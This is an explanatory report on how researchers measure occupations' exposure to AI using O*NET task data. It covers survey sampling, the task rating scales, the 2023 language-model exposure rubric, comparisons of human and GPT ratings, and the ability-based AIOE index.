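# Measuring Occupational and Industry Exposure to AI with O*NET Task Ratings

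## What O*NET records about tasks, and what it does not

An occupation's exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which AI could help with or perform its work. Economists and government agencies use exposure scores to assess which workers and industries AI is likely to reach first. Because nobody can observe exposure directly, researchers list what people in an occupation do, judge each item against the abilities of current AI systems, and average the judgments into a score. In the United States, the list usually comes from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI and work for the O*NET program in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* and found that 16 used O*NET data.

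The procedure rests on what labor economists call the task-based view of work, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and technology acts on those tasks. A spreadsheet adds columns for an accountant but leaves the client meetings and judgment calls, perhaps with more time for them. The effect on the job depends on which tasks changed and how much they mattered to the rest. Researchers ask about individual tasks because whether AI can do accounting as a whole is too broad a question to answer well. Some researchers skip this step. Putka and colleagues note that Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates were made directly for whole occupations. A drawback of the task-based approach is that it treats a job as the sum of its listed tasks, although the tasks depend on one another and the handovers between them are also work.

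### Occupations, tasks and activities

O*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalogue, and the Department of Labor has collected survey data for it since 2001. Job seekers, career counselors, employers and public workforce agencies use it to find out what an occupation involves. Its founders did not design it to measure technology, which explains several of its gaps.

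O*NET gives every occupation an eight-digit code. The first six digits come from the Standard Occupational Classification, which federal statistical agencies share, and the last two let O*NET split an occupation into specialties. For example, code 11-9041.01 covers managers who develop biofuels, a specialty within 11-9041. Release 31.0, published in August 2026, lists 1,016 codes, but O*NET's *Task Ratings* covers only 911 occupations.

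The basic unit is the task statement, one sentence describing one duty. Release 31.0 has 18,838 of them, around twenty per occupation. Each belongs to only one occupation, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*, so occupations that share a duty have separate statements for it, often with different wording and ratings.

To connect similar duties across occupations, O*NET's analysts link task statements to a hierarchy of more general descriptions of work. The most specific level has 2,087 detailed work activities (DWAs), such as "Study details of musical compositions." That activity belongs to "Study details of artistic productions," one of 332 intermediate activities, which belongs to "Getting Information," one of 41 general activities. Every detailed activity has exactly one intermediate parent, and every intermediate activity has exactly one general parent (O*NET *Data Dictionary*, 2026).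 A task, however, can be linked to several detailed activities, and some tasks are linked to none.

Putka and colleagues found studies that rated AI's abilities at each of these levels. The choice of level matters because the higher levels are very broad. In the worker questionnaire, the examples for "Getting information" range from following a standard blueprint to studying international tax laws. A researcher who gives that activity one rating is rating AI's ability the same for both.

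### Who supplies the ratings

Most task ratings come from people who hold the job. RTI International, the research institute that runs the survey, samples businesses from a commercial list of roughly 18 million establishments, favoring those likely to employ more people in the target occupations. A contact at each participating business gives questionnaires to randomly selected employees. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement for O*NET Data Collection Program* (2024), its application for permission to continue the survey, calls this the Establishment Method and reports that O*NET has used it for about 75% of occupations. Each worker is randomly assigned one of three questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or work context, and all workers also rate a list of tasks for their own occupation.

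For the other quarter, the department relies on occupation experts, who are supervisors, trainers and experienced workers found mainly through professional and trade associations. It uses them when an occupation is very small, new, or scattered in places that are hard to reach. They know the work well but are not a representative sample of the people who do it. Of the 26 experts who described fire-prevention engineering, 96% had at least ten years' experience, and novices may spend their days quite differently. Users also have less information for judging expert ratings. For example, the ratings of marine engineers' work activities, from 17 or 18 experts, have no standard errors or warning flags.

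O*NET is relying more on experts because fewer employers and workers respond than before. The U.S. Department of Labor expects that the share of occupations rated by experts could rise from 25% to 40% by February 2027. It has also enlarged its business samples and proposed experiments to test whether incentives raise response rates and reduce nonresponse bias. Published response rates can overstate participation. For industrial engineers, whose data date from 2020, the employee response rate was 68.4%, from 84 completed questionnaires. That rate covers only workers in businesses that had already agreed to take part, so the share of the intended sample that responded was lower.

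The survey's sampling list for an occupation also has to cover only half of its workers, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018). The department tested the effect of this by cutting data sets with at least 80% coverage down to 50% and recomputing a selection of estimates. Almost all the differences were very small and fell evenly on both sides of zero. This is decent evidence that lower coverage doesn't systematically bias the estimates, but it is weaker evidence about any single occupation where the workers left out are in a different kind of business from those covered.

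### Three scales and one rule

The worker questionnaire, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Establishment Work Activities Questionnaire* (2025), defines a task as "an action or set of actions performed together to accomplish an objective." Workers answer up to three questions about each task, skipping the last two if they answer "no" to the first.

| Scale | Question | Possible answers | What the database holds |
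|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Is the task relevant at all to your current job? | Yes; no | Percentage answering yes |
| Frequency | How often do you perform it? | Seven steps: at most once a year; more often than yearly; more often than monthly; more often than weekly; daily; several times a day; at least every hour | Percentage giving each of the seven answers |
| Importance | How important is it to performance of your job? | Not important; somewhat important; important; very important; extremely important | Mean score from 1 to 5 |

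None of the three ratings measures how much time workers spend on a task. "Several times per day" could mean a handful of two-minute phone calls or most of a shift. To estimate what share of a working week AI could affect, researchers have to estimate hours from another source or assume that importance or frequency is a fair substitute.

The scales also differ in precision. For one task of shuttle drivers and chauffeurs, 62 workers rated importance at 4.84 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.70 to 4.98. The frequency estimates for the same task are much less precise. An estimated 83% of drivers do it daily, but the interval runs from 50% to 96%. O*NET flags an estimate as imprecise if it comes from fewer than ten people, if it comes from fewer than fifteen who all gave the same answer, or if its standard error is more than half the estimate. It advises users to consider leaving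 such figures out.

O*NET uses relevance and importance ratings to label tasks as core or supplemental, and many exposure scores rely on these labels. A task is core if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and its mean importance is at least 3.0. All other rated tasks are supplemental. Because the cutoffs apply to survey estimates, a task near a cutoff can change label through sampling error alone. With 60 respondents, even a simple random sample has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either side of 67%.

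A few occupations have task statements but no ratings yet. For example, analysts wrote the task list for cardiologists in December 2025, and in May 2026 its tasks still had no scores or core labels.

### Bookkeeping clerks as an example

In January 2026, O*NET listed 28 tasks for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, 13 of them core and 15 supplemental. The public website shows importance on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 corresponds to 1 in the database and 100 to 5. The table gives seven of the tasks, with approximate equivalents of their importance scores on the database's scale.

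| Task | Importance (0–100) | Importance (1–5) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate computers programmed with accounting software to record, store, and analyze information | 94 | 4.8 | Core |
| Check figures, postings, and documents for correct entry, mathematical accuracy, and proper codes | 92 | 4.7 | Core |
| Use 10-key calculators, typewriters and copy machines for calculations and documents | 87 | 4.5 | Core |
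| Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information | 78 | 4.1 | Core |
| Prepare and process payroll information | 93 | 4.7 | Supplemental |
| Reconcile records of bank transactions | 85 | 4.4 | Supplemental |
| Maintain inventory records | 64 | 3.6 | Supplemental |

Payroll has the second-highest importance rating on the list, 4.7, yet it is classed as supplemental. Since 4.7 is far above the 3.0 cutoff for importance, payroll must have missed the relevance cutoff, which means that fewer than 67% of the clerks called it part of their job. The importance rating must therefore be an average among only the clerks who do the task. If a third of all clerks had been counted as answering "not important," the mean could not have passed about 3.7, even with every other clerk at the maximum. A task can therefore have a high importance rating even if many workers in the occupation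 never do it.

The other 14 supplemental tasks also clear the importance bar, even inventory records, the lowest rated, so for this occupation the label depends on relevance alone. Some clerks run the payroll and others only match invoices, but the list combines their tasks into one description that fits few actual clerks. Researchers who drop supplemental tasks, or give them less weight, exclude or discount payroll and bank reconciliation, both of which software could plausibly do.

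O*NET's task statements give little detail. "Reconcile records of bank transactions" leaves out nearly everything that would decide whether an AI system could do the task, such as whether the records are on paper, whether the system can reach the bank's data, how serious a mistake would be, and who has to sign off. The statements also vary widely in scope. One bookkeeping task is to comply with all federal, state and company policies, while another is to compare computer printouts with handwritten journals. Mentions of typewriters suggest that some of the wording is out of date, although O*NET does add and rewrite statements as new surveys and analysts' research come in.

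### No rating of what AI can do

O*NET release 31.0 does not rate whether AI can perform a task, and it has no AI scores for activities or occupations. Its files cover skills, knowledge, abilities, education, interests, work styles, tasks, activities, working conditions and job titles. Researchers, companies and other agencies produced all the AI ratings attached to O*NET tasks, and each rating reflects its makers' definition of AI at the time. The O*NET program has begun to consider creating its own AI ratings, and Putka and colleagues wrote their review to recommend some.

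Some recent O*NET data on work styles and career interests carry the source label "AI/Expert" or come from a similar hybrid method, because O*NET now uses AI as a rater alongside human experts. These data describe which traits help a worker in an occupation and what kinds of activity the occupation offers. The mention of AI can mislead readers, because the data contain no information about AI doing the work.

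O*NET's closest equivalent to a technology rating is one of the 57 questions in its *Work Context Questionnaire*, which covers the setting, hazards and pace of a job. Question 49 is "How automated is your current job?" The five possible answers range from "not at all automated" to "completely automated." Among the bookkeeping clerks, 35% answered not at all, 17% slightly, 27% moderately and 21% highly. These answers vary widely for people whose most important task is operating accounting software. The clerks may have very different jobs, or they may understand the word "automated" differently, and the published figures don't show which.

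Even if workers agreed perfectly about how automated their job is, their answers could not replace an AI rating. They describe the present, so they do not show what a newer system could do. They cover the job as a whole, so they cannot show that payroll is easier to automate than handling an angry supplier. They also do not distinguish between conveyor belts, spreadsheets and language models. Only about a third of the sample answers the question, because each worker receives only one of the three questionnaires.

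Some analysts have still used the item to predict future automation. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, combined it with May 2023 employment figures to estimate how much US employment faces different levels of risk from automation. But a high score alone doesn't show whether a job is likely to be automated further. The job may suit machines and see more automation, or machines may already do all the tasks they can, leaving only those that are hard to automate.

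O*NET announced in *What's New?* in September 2026 that a future release will expand the work context items from 57 to 81. The additions it names, which include remote work, electronic performance monitoring, digital collaboration and screen exposure, describe how people work with technology. None of them rates AI's ability to do the work.

### What exposure means, and what it does not

The AI ratings come from outside O*NET, so their meaning depends on what the rater set out to judge, and studies use overlapping terms for different things. For example, the task of preparing a payroll is exposed if an AI system could do it, or help a clerk do it, to an acceptable standard. The task is automated if the system does it in the clerk's place, and augmented if the clerk still does it with the system's help, perhaps faster or with fewer errors. Adoption means that a particular firm has bought the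 system and its clerk uses it. Job loss depends on the employer, who might cut a position, give the clerk more work, or take on more clients because bookkeeping has become cheaper.

Any of these steps can happen without leading to the next. A firm may keep payroll away from AI because of privacy rules, or because its old software cannot connect to newer systems. A clerk who hands over payroll still has up to 27 other tasks on the list. An employer can also cut clerks for reasons unrelated to AI. Exposure therefore measures what is technically possible and does not forecast employment.

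Many researchers deliberately measure exposure without specifying whether AI will assist workers or replace them. Putka and colleagues report that Felten, Raj and Seamans, who built a widely used index, called themselves "agnostic" about whether or when AI would augment or replace human labor. Other researchers try to separate the two effects. In the review's classification, seven of the 19 studies measure general exposure, three measure automation alone, one measures augmentation alone, and seven cover both automation and augmentation. The last borrows several earlier measures. Two scores for the same occupation can therefore differ without either being wrong, because one may count tasks in which AI only assists while the other counts only tasks AI can take over.

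The studies also differ in their evidence about AI. By the same review's count, 15 of the 19 start from capability, meaning what AI can do in principle, and four start from records of what people use AI products to do. Usage records are closer to adoption because they capture actual use, but they cover only the tasks that users of one product chose to bring to it. A task missing from them may be one that AI handles well but nobody has tried.

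## How raters classify tasks as exposed to language models

Since O*NET has no AI ratings, researchers need a rubric, a set of written instructions that raters use to assign each task to a class. The rubric behind the most widely cited exposure scores dates from 2023 and is based on one question about time. It was developed from an older rubric with 23 statements about machine learning.

### The older rubric: suitability for machine learning

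Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program improves with experience instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In *What Can Machines Learn*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) studied which work it suits. One criterion was that people can measure the actions and results well enough for a program to learn the link between them. Their rubric had 23 statements about a piece of work, which raters marked on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." High scores meant the work suited machine learning.

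The raters were workers on CrowdFlower, a website that pays people for small online jobs. They rated the 2,069 detailed work activities that O*NET had at the time instead of its 18,156 tasks, which cut the rating work by almost nine-tenths. Ten people scored each activity, according to slides on the project, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied each activity's score to the tasks linked to it, and used the task scores to score 964 occupations.

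Half of all occupations score between 3.40 and 3.50. Massage therapists have the lowest score, 2.78, and concierges and mechanical drafters share the highest, 3.90. Individual tasks range more widely, from 2.38 to 4.48, but averaging them within occupations evens out most of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that few if any occupations consisted entirely of suitable tasks. Their main conclusion was that machine learning would likely lead to the redesign of jobs more than to their full automation. The ranking is fragile because it rests on the opinions of crowd workers, and two occupations near the middle may differ by only a few hundredths of a point.

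The scores measure technical feasibility and leave out cost, law and custom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warned that the rubric would need updating as machine learning advanced. Within five years, ChatGPT had made language models the technology people most wanted to assess.

### One question about time

Daniel Rock, one of the three, returned to the problem with three researchers at OpenAI in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). For each task, they asked whether access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality. Quality counted as equal if whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

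Raters put each task in one of four classes. The examples for E0, E1 and E2 in the table below come from the rubric. The rubric has no worked example for E3, so the table uses one of the bookkeeping clerks' tasks that would fit.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0, not exposed | A language model does not halve the time, or it makes the result worse | Inspectors and testers: adjust, clean or repair products or equipment to correct defects |
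| E1, directly exposed | A language model in a plain chat window halves the time | Computer research scientists: apply theoretical expertise to create or apply new technology |
| E2, exposed with added software | The model alone does not halve the time, but software that someone could build on it would | Schedule dining reservations |
| E3, exposed with image capabilities | The time falls significantly only if the system can also read or create images | Bookkeeping clerks: match order forms with invoices, if the forms are scanned paper |

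E3 existed only to make rating easier. Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in all their results.

The rubric also told raters what kind of model to imagine, one that is modest by today's standards. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) reused the rubric. In its version, the model takes in up to 2,000 words and has no information from the past year unless the user supplies it. The worker using it has average expertise, a laptop and whatever software or computer equipment the task mentions.

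A task is E1 if it consists mainly of things this model could do unaided, such as writing and editing text or code, translating, answering emails or summarizing a medium-length document. E2 covers abilities that needed extra software in early 2023, such as summarizing longer documents, looking up current facts on the internet and searching an organization's own files.

### Instructions for borderline cases

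Most of the instructions for hard cases favor E0, and raters had to choose E0 when in doubt. E0 covers work that needs a lot of human interaction, precise measurement, close inspection of images, or any walking or use of the hands. It also covers work that the law reserves for people and final decisions that affect someone's livelihood, such as hiring or grading. Recommendations do not count as final decisions, so ranking job applicants for a manager could be E2, while choosing whom to hire is E0. If ordinary software already does a task, the task is exposed only if a language model would speed it up further.

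The worked examples do not always follow these rules. Dining reservations are rated E2, although according to the explanation, services such as Resy already automate them and a language model's contribution is unclear. Read literally, the rule about hands excludes any task with a physical step, but the explanation for the equipment-repair example uses the looser test that more than half of the task is physical. The explanation for the E1 example about research scientists is that a model can learn theoretical expertise in training, which does not address how much time the model would save.

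O*NET's one-line task statements also leave raters room to differ. Bookkeeping clerks "reconcile records of bank transactions," and a careful rater could put this task in any of three classes without misreading the instructions. A rater could choose E1 because maintaining written records is on the E1 list of abilities. A rater who thinks about access to the bank's data might choose E2, because searching an organization's own data is on the E2 list. A rater who knows that accounting programs already match transactions could choose E0.

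### Human ratings and GPT-4 ratings

Eloundou and colleagues collected two sets of ratings. For the first, people rated O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, much as the CrowdFlower workers had, and a subset of the tasks. The researchers rated the activities that clearly needed physical effort or manual skill. The rest were rated by annotators who had reviewed model output for OpenAI's alignment work, which aims to make models behave as people intend. These annotators knew what language models could do, but they did not come from a wide range of occupations and mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to.

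The researchers then had to turn activity labels into task labels. O*NET links the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" to a task of casino cage workers, cashing checks for patrons, and to a task of online merchants. The activity's label therefore affects the labels of both tasks, although only the first involves handling cash at a counter. O*NET links other tasks to several activities. For example, acute care nurses set up and monitor ventilators and catheters, a task linked both to operating medical instruments and to preparing supplies.

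Eloundou and colleagues tried several ways of combining the labels. Agreement stayed about the same even when they used whichever human label matched the model's, if any did. Annotators rated a task directly if it had no linked activity or if its activity labels gave no clear answer. The researchers also collected extra labels where raters disagreed strongly.

The second set of ratings came from an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It rated all 19,265 tasks directly, each paired with its occupation. Most of the human raters lacked this information, so differences between the two sets reflect both who did the rating and what they were rating.

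Eloundou and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to a sample of their own labels. This tuning partly explains why GPT-4 and people agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The researchers used the human ratings for their main results and warned against treating any set of ratings as definitive.

### How often the raters agreed

The table compares GPT-4's ratings with the human ratings and with the ratings GPT-4 gave under a slightly different prompt. Agreement is the share of tasks that got the same label in both sets of ratings. The correlation is 1 if the two sets move together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

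| What the raters had to agree on | Humans and GPT-4: agreement | Humans and GPT-4: correlation | GPT-4 under two prompts: agreement | GPT-4 under two prompts: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the task is E1 | 80.8% | 0.22 | 91.1% | 0.61 |
| Whether it is E0, E1 or E2 | 65.6% | 0.59 | 76.0% | 0.71 |
| Whether it is exposed at all (E1 or E2) | 82.1% | 0.65 | 82.4% | 0.68 |

Humans and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 (directly exposed) for 80.8% of tasks, mostly because few tasks are E1. Humans gave that label to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%. Two raters who assigned E1 at random at those rates would still agree on about 75% of tasks, nearly always because neither chose E1. The correlation of 0.22 is a better measure of agreement. The published rates imply that humans and GPT-4 both chose E1 for about 5% of tasks, so each gave the label to only about a third of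 the tasks that the other labeled E1.

The raters agreed much more on whether a task is exposed to language models at all than on whether a chat window is enough or the task needs added software. They agreed on exposure 82% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Averaging over an occupation's twenty or so tasks cancels some of the disagreement between human and GPT-4 ratings, and the resulting occupation scores are similar for most of the range. They differ more near the top, where human scores tend to be higher. The human and GPT-4 lists of the five occupations with the largest share of E1 tasks have no occupation in common. Interpreters and translators top the human list at 76.5%, and mathematicians top GPT-4's at 100%.

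### The same rubric with GPT-3.5

Eisfeldt and colleagues needed their own task ratings to study how ChatGPT's release had changed the value of firms with exposed workforces. On March 29, 2023, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, rate the same 19,265 tasks. Each request contained the rubric, two worked examples in random order, and a task with its occupation. The model had to reason step by step, choose a label and give a confidence level.

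Eisfeldt and colleagues describe the model as a research assistant that sorts tasks into categories people had already defined, and so needs no special insight into its own abilities. The model took under two days to do work that they estimate would have taken a human assistant at least 200 hours.

The researchers checked the ratings on random samples of 100 tasks. Three runs of the model gave the same answer between 88% and 96% of the time. The researchers then compared the model's labels with those of two research assistants and one of the researchers. The model's labels matched theirs on 72% to 86% of tasks, depending on the person and the question, while the people agreed with each other on 73% to 83%. With only 100 tasks, each percentage is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the model agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other. The consistency between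 runs is less informative, since a model that misclassifies a kind of task will tend to do so every time.

The ratings differ from the earlier ones mainly in the share classified as E2. In the table, the E2 figures for the human and GPT-4 ratings are the share exposed at all minus the share directly exposed.

| Rater | E1 | E2 | Exposed at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Eloundou and colleagues) | 15% | 32% | 47% |
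| GPT-4 (Eloundou and colleagues) | 14% | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Eisfeldt and colleagues) | 14% | 22% | 36% |

Direct exposure is almost the same in every row, but the highest E2 share is nearly double the lowest. A likely reason is that a task is E2 if it is "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time it takes, and raters differ in what they find easy to imagine. Image abilities do not explain the gap, because the tasks that need them (E3), which Eisfeldt and colleagues counted as not exposed, made up only 0.6% of the total.

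### The headline results and what they depend on

The 2023 study is best known for estimating that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. Both estimates count an E1 task fully and an E2 task as half, a compromise between ignoring the added software that E2 tasks depend on and assuming that all of it will be built.

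Each E2 task counts as half a task in the share of tasks "exposed". An occupation with twenty tasks therefore reaches 10% with two E1 tasks, or with four E2 tasks and no E1 tasks. The 80% of workers above the 10% threshold are in occupations with at least a few tasks that a language model could speed up. An occupation with no E1 tasks reaches the 50% threshold only if all its tasks are E2. If 90% of its tasks are E2 and the rest are E0, it scores 45% and its workers are not counted in the 19% above that threshold, even though nearly all its tasks are rated as exposed.

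The share of workers in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed depends heavily on how much E2 tasks count. By the human ratings, it is 2.4% if they count for nothing and 49.6% if they count in full. The later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science* (2024), has a similar gap. About 1.8% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by the model alone, compared with just over 46% when current and likely future software is included. Nearly all of the larger figure therefore depends on software that, in many cases, did not exist when the raters made their judgments.

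The results also depend on the rater. When E2 tasks count in full, every task is exposed in 86 occupations by GPT-4's labels, including accountants and auditors, and in 15 by human labels. The worker percentages also rest on the assumption that everyone in an occupation does all of its tasks, which is not true of the bookkeeping clerks. The employment figures, from government data for 2020 and 2021, mostly leave out self-employed people.

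The results for individual occupations differ from those of the 2018 rubric, sometimes sharply. Animal scientists had the second-lowest suitability for machine learning, yet human raters in 2023 put two-thirds of their tasks in E1. Suitability for machine learning had almost no relation to wages, with a correlation of −0.14, while exposure to language models generally rises with pay. Some of the difference comes from the change in technology, since models that write well can help with work that earlier systems could not. Some must come from asking a different question and from replacing crowd workers with raters who knew the technology. The published scores are not enough to separate these causes. In the 2023 ratings, 34 occupations had no exposed tasks under any measure, including dishwashers, stonemasons and roof bolters in mines.

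### Why halving the time is not automation

A rater who chooses E1 judges that a person with a language model would finish the task in half the time or less. The person may still do the harder part of the work. For example, drafting a contract is exposed if having a model write it and a lawyer check it takes at most half the usual time, even though the lawyer's work is still needed. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as a proxy for economic impact that does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

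Raters do not classify every task that machines can do alone as exposed. They rate a task such as preparing payrolls E0 if software already does it without a language model and a language model would add nothing. They also rate a task E0 if the law requires a person to do it, even if a model could do it perfectly. E0 therefore includes work that AI cannot do, work that it is not legally allowed to do, and work that other machines already do.

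The 50% threshold may still be a rough indicator of automation. In their trial labeling, Eloundou and colleagues found that a 50% time saving corresponded closely to whether the model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. But they had also written the rubric, and they judged descriptions of tasks without watching anyone do the work.

Newer studies test models on actual work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, uses tasks for 44 occupations built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, so that judges can compare a model's output with an expert's. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test, the Remote Labor Index, which gave AI agents real remote-work projects. When the index came out in 2025, the best agents completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably. That result is consistent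 with the 2023 ratings, because a model that cannot finish a project can still halve the time a person spends on parts of it.

### What a 50% cut-off loses

Eloundou and colleagues called the cut-off somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could understand it easily, and because they expected firms to adopt AI first where it saved a lot of time. They also set it high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of their estimates.

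Because raters use a cut-off, an occupation's exposure score does not measure how much time its workers would save. For example, two occupations might each have ten tasks that take up equal parts of the week. In the first, a language model cuts the time for every task by 40%. No task reaches the cut-off, so the occupation's exposure is zero, although its workers save 40% of their week. In the second, the model halves the time for five tasks and does nothing for the rest, so the occupation is 50% exposed, but its workers save only 25% of their week. Real occupations are less tidy, but moderate savings across many tasks will always count for less than large savings on a few.

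The 50% cut-off treats a task the same whether a model halves the time it takes or almost eliminates it, though an employer might respond very differently to the two. Writing a report does not count as exposed if a model improves the report without saving time. Modest errors in estimating time savings can also change a task's label, since a rater who estimates 45% and one who estimates 55% would classify the same task differently.

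O*NET does not record how long tasks take, so raters had no time data to use. Under the rubric, raters who were unsure were to consider whether the tools would expose most of a task's subtasks. Counting subtasks is easier than estimating minutes, but it works only if the subtasks take similar amounts of time. For example, reading a patient's file and writing up a visit may be two of a task's three subtasks but take less time than the third, the examination.

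### The limits that Eloundou and colleagues named

The most serious limit is that a job may be more than its listed tasks. Any task-based approach faces this problem, and better raters would not solve it. Eloundou and colleagues were also unsure that a task list captures the unspoken skills a job requires. They wrote that if dividing jobs into tasks does not represent how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated."

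The researchers also named weaknesses in the rating. The human raters did not know the occupations they were judging, and the researchers thought good labels would need people who do those jobs or know them in depth. GPT-4's answers changed with the wording of the rubric, the order of the prompt and the examples in it. The researchers did not study disagreement systematically, but they noticed that humans and the model tended to have trouble with three kinds of work: work in which several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings and negotiations; work in which rules or custom call for human judgment; and work that existing technology can already automate. The rubric has explicit rules on legal requirements and existing technology, but they had not settled those cases.

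The analysis covers only the United States and rests on what people in 2023 expected of the technology. It gives no timetable for adoption, which depends on cost, trust, regulation and firms' willingness to reorganize.

Lund and colleagues, at the research group Cohere Labs, argue that others often leave out these cautions when they reuse the scores. Policy studies have kept citing the 2023 figures on which workers need support, long after the models changed. Researchers in Denmark and the United Kingdom have applied the scores by translating American occupation codes into other systems. The Danish study had to drop occupations without a clean match, and the British one had to assume that matched occupations involve the same work.

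In their otherwise careful critique, Lund and colleagues loosely describe the scores as designed to show whether GPT-4 can perform economically valuable tasks. Raters judged whether a language model could halve the time a person takes to do a task. The models then available in ChatGPT belonged to the older GPT-3.5 family, although what the researchers had seen of GPT-4 strongly influenced the project.

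## Exposure inferred from abilities and patents

Two indices slightly older than the 2023 rubric score occupations without requiring raters to judge whether AI can do each of thousands of tasks. Ed Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from the abilities a job requires, such as understanding speech or keeping a steady hand, and measured how closely AI applications relate to them. Michael Webb started from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar wording in O*NET's task statements.

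### From applications to abilities to occupations

O*NET describes every occupation using the same 52 abilities, rating each for importance (how much it matters to the job) and level (how much of it the job demands). One judgment about an ability therefore applies to every job that uses it.

The AI occupational exposure index (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, links these abilities to ten AI applications: abstract strategy games, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, generating images, reading comprehension, language modeling, translation, speech recognition and recognizing instrumental tracks in music. The list came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that kept statistics on AI's progress.

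Felten, Raj and Seamans had members of the public judge 520 pairs, each matching one of ten applications with one of 52 abilities. That is far fewer than O*NET's 19,000 or so tasks. According to Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, a comparison of several exposure indices, they surveyed 2,000 people in the United States, 200 for each application, through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Respondents considered whether the application could be used for each ability, and their answers gave every pair a relatedness score. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, report that oral comprehension has a score of 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition.

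The index then takes two steps. The scores for each ability are added up across the applications:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \alpha_i \, x_{ij}$$

An occupation's score is the weighted average of these sums over its abilities:

$$\text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j \, L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}$$

- $i$ is an AI application, $j$ an ability and $k$ an occupation.
- $x_{ij}$ is the relatedness score between application $i$ and ability $j$.
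- $\alpha_i$ is the weight on application $i$, which was 1 for all ten in 2021.
- $A_j$ is the exposure of ability $j$, which is the same in every occupation.
- $L_{jk}$ is the level of ability $j$ in occupation $k$. Felten, Raj and Seamans call it "prevalence."
- $I_{jk}$ is the importance of ability $j$ in occupation $k$, on a scale that gives it the same weight as $L_{jk}$.

A simplified example with two applications and three abilities shows the arithmetic. The oral comprehension scores are the real ones above, and the other numbers are invented.

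| Ability | Translation | Image recognition | Exposure of the ability | Level × importance, telephone agent | Level × importance, jeweler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral comprehension | 0.89 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Near vision | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Arm-hand steadiness | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

The telephone agent's score is (0.54 × 1.26 + 0.30 × 1.00 + 0.02 × 0.20) ÷ 0.86, or 1.14. The same calculation gives the jeweler 0.67, because nearly half of the jeweler's weight is on a steady hand, an ability that has little to do with either application.

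Dividing by the total weight makes the score depend only on the mix of abilities, so a job that requires a little of everything scores the same as one that requires a lot of everything in the same proportions. Felten, Raj and Seamans also standardized the scores, so that 0 is average exposure and the standard deviation is 1. The scores range from −2.67 to 1.53 across 774 occupations, and therefore can't be read as shares of tasks or working time.

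### How the application weights changed the ranking

The first version weighted each category of AI by its measured rate of progress. In a 2017 draft of that version, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, Felten, Raj and Seamans took 16 categories from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and calculated how fast error rates had fallen in each. Real-time video games had the fastest progress (0.271), followed by image recognition (0.230). Language modeling had 0.013. Seven categories, including conversation and writing computer programs, got a weight of zero because the foundation had little or no data on their past progress.

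*A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018) applied its method to AI advances between 2010 and 2015. Its successor, the AI Occupational Impact measure in *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2019), also linked advances in specific applications to abilities. The 2021 index gave every application the same weight, while *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) set the weight on language modeling to 1 and the weights on the other nine applications to 0.

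| Version | Application weights | Who linked applications to abilities | Three highest-ranked occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 draft | Measured progress in each category | Computer science PhD students and the researchers | Airline pilots; physicists; surgeons |
| 2021 index | 1 for each of ten applications | 2,000 survey respondents | Genetic counselors; financial examiners; actuaries |
| 2023 language variant | 1 for language modeling, 0 for the rest | The same respondents | Telemarketers; college teachers of English; college teachers of foreign languages |

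Telemarketers went from the second-lowest place in 2017 to the highest in 2023. The weights don't explain the whole change, since the 2021 index also had a new list of applications and new people linking them to abilities. The 2017 draft contains a cleaner test, which assumes an advance in one category at a time and holds everything else constant. Telemarketers were the least affected occupation when the advance was in image recognition or video games, but they were no longer in the bottom ten when it was in speech recognition.

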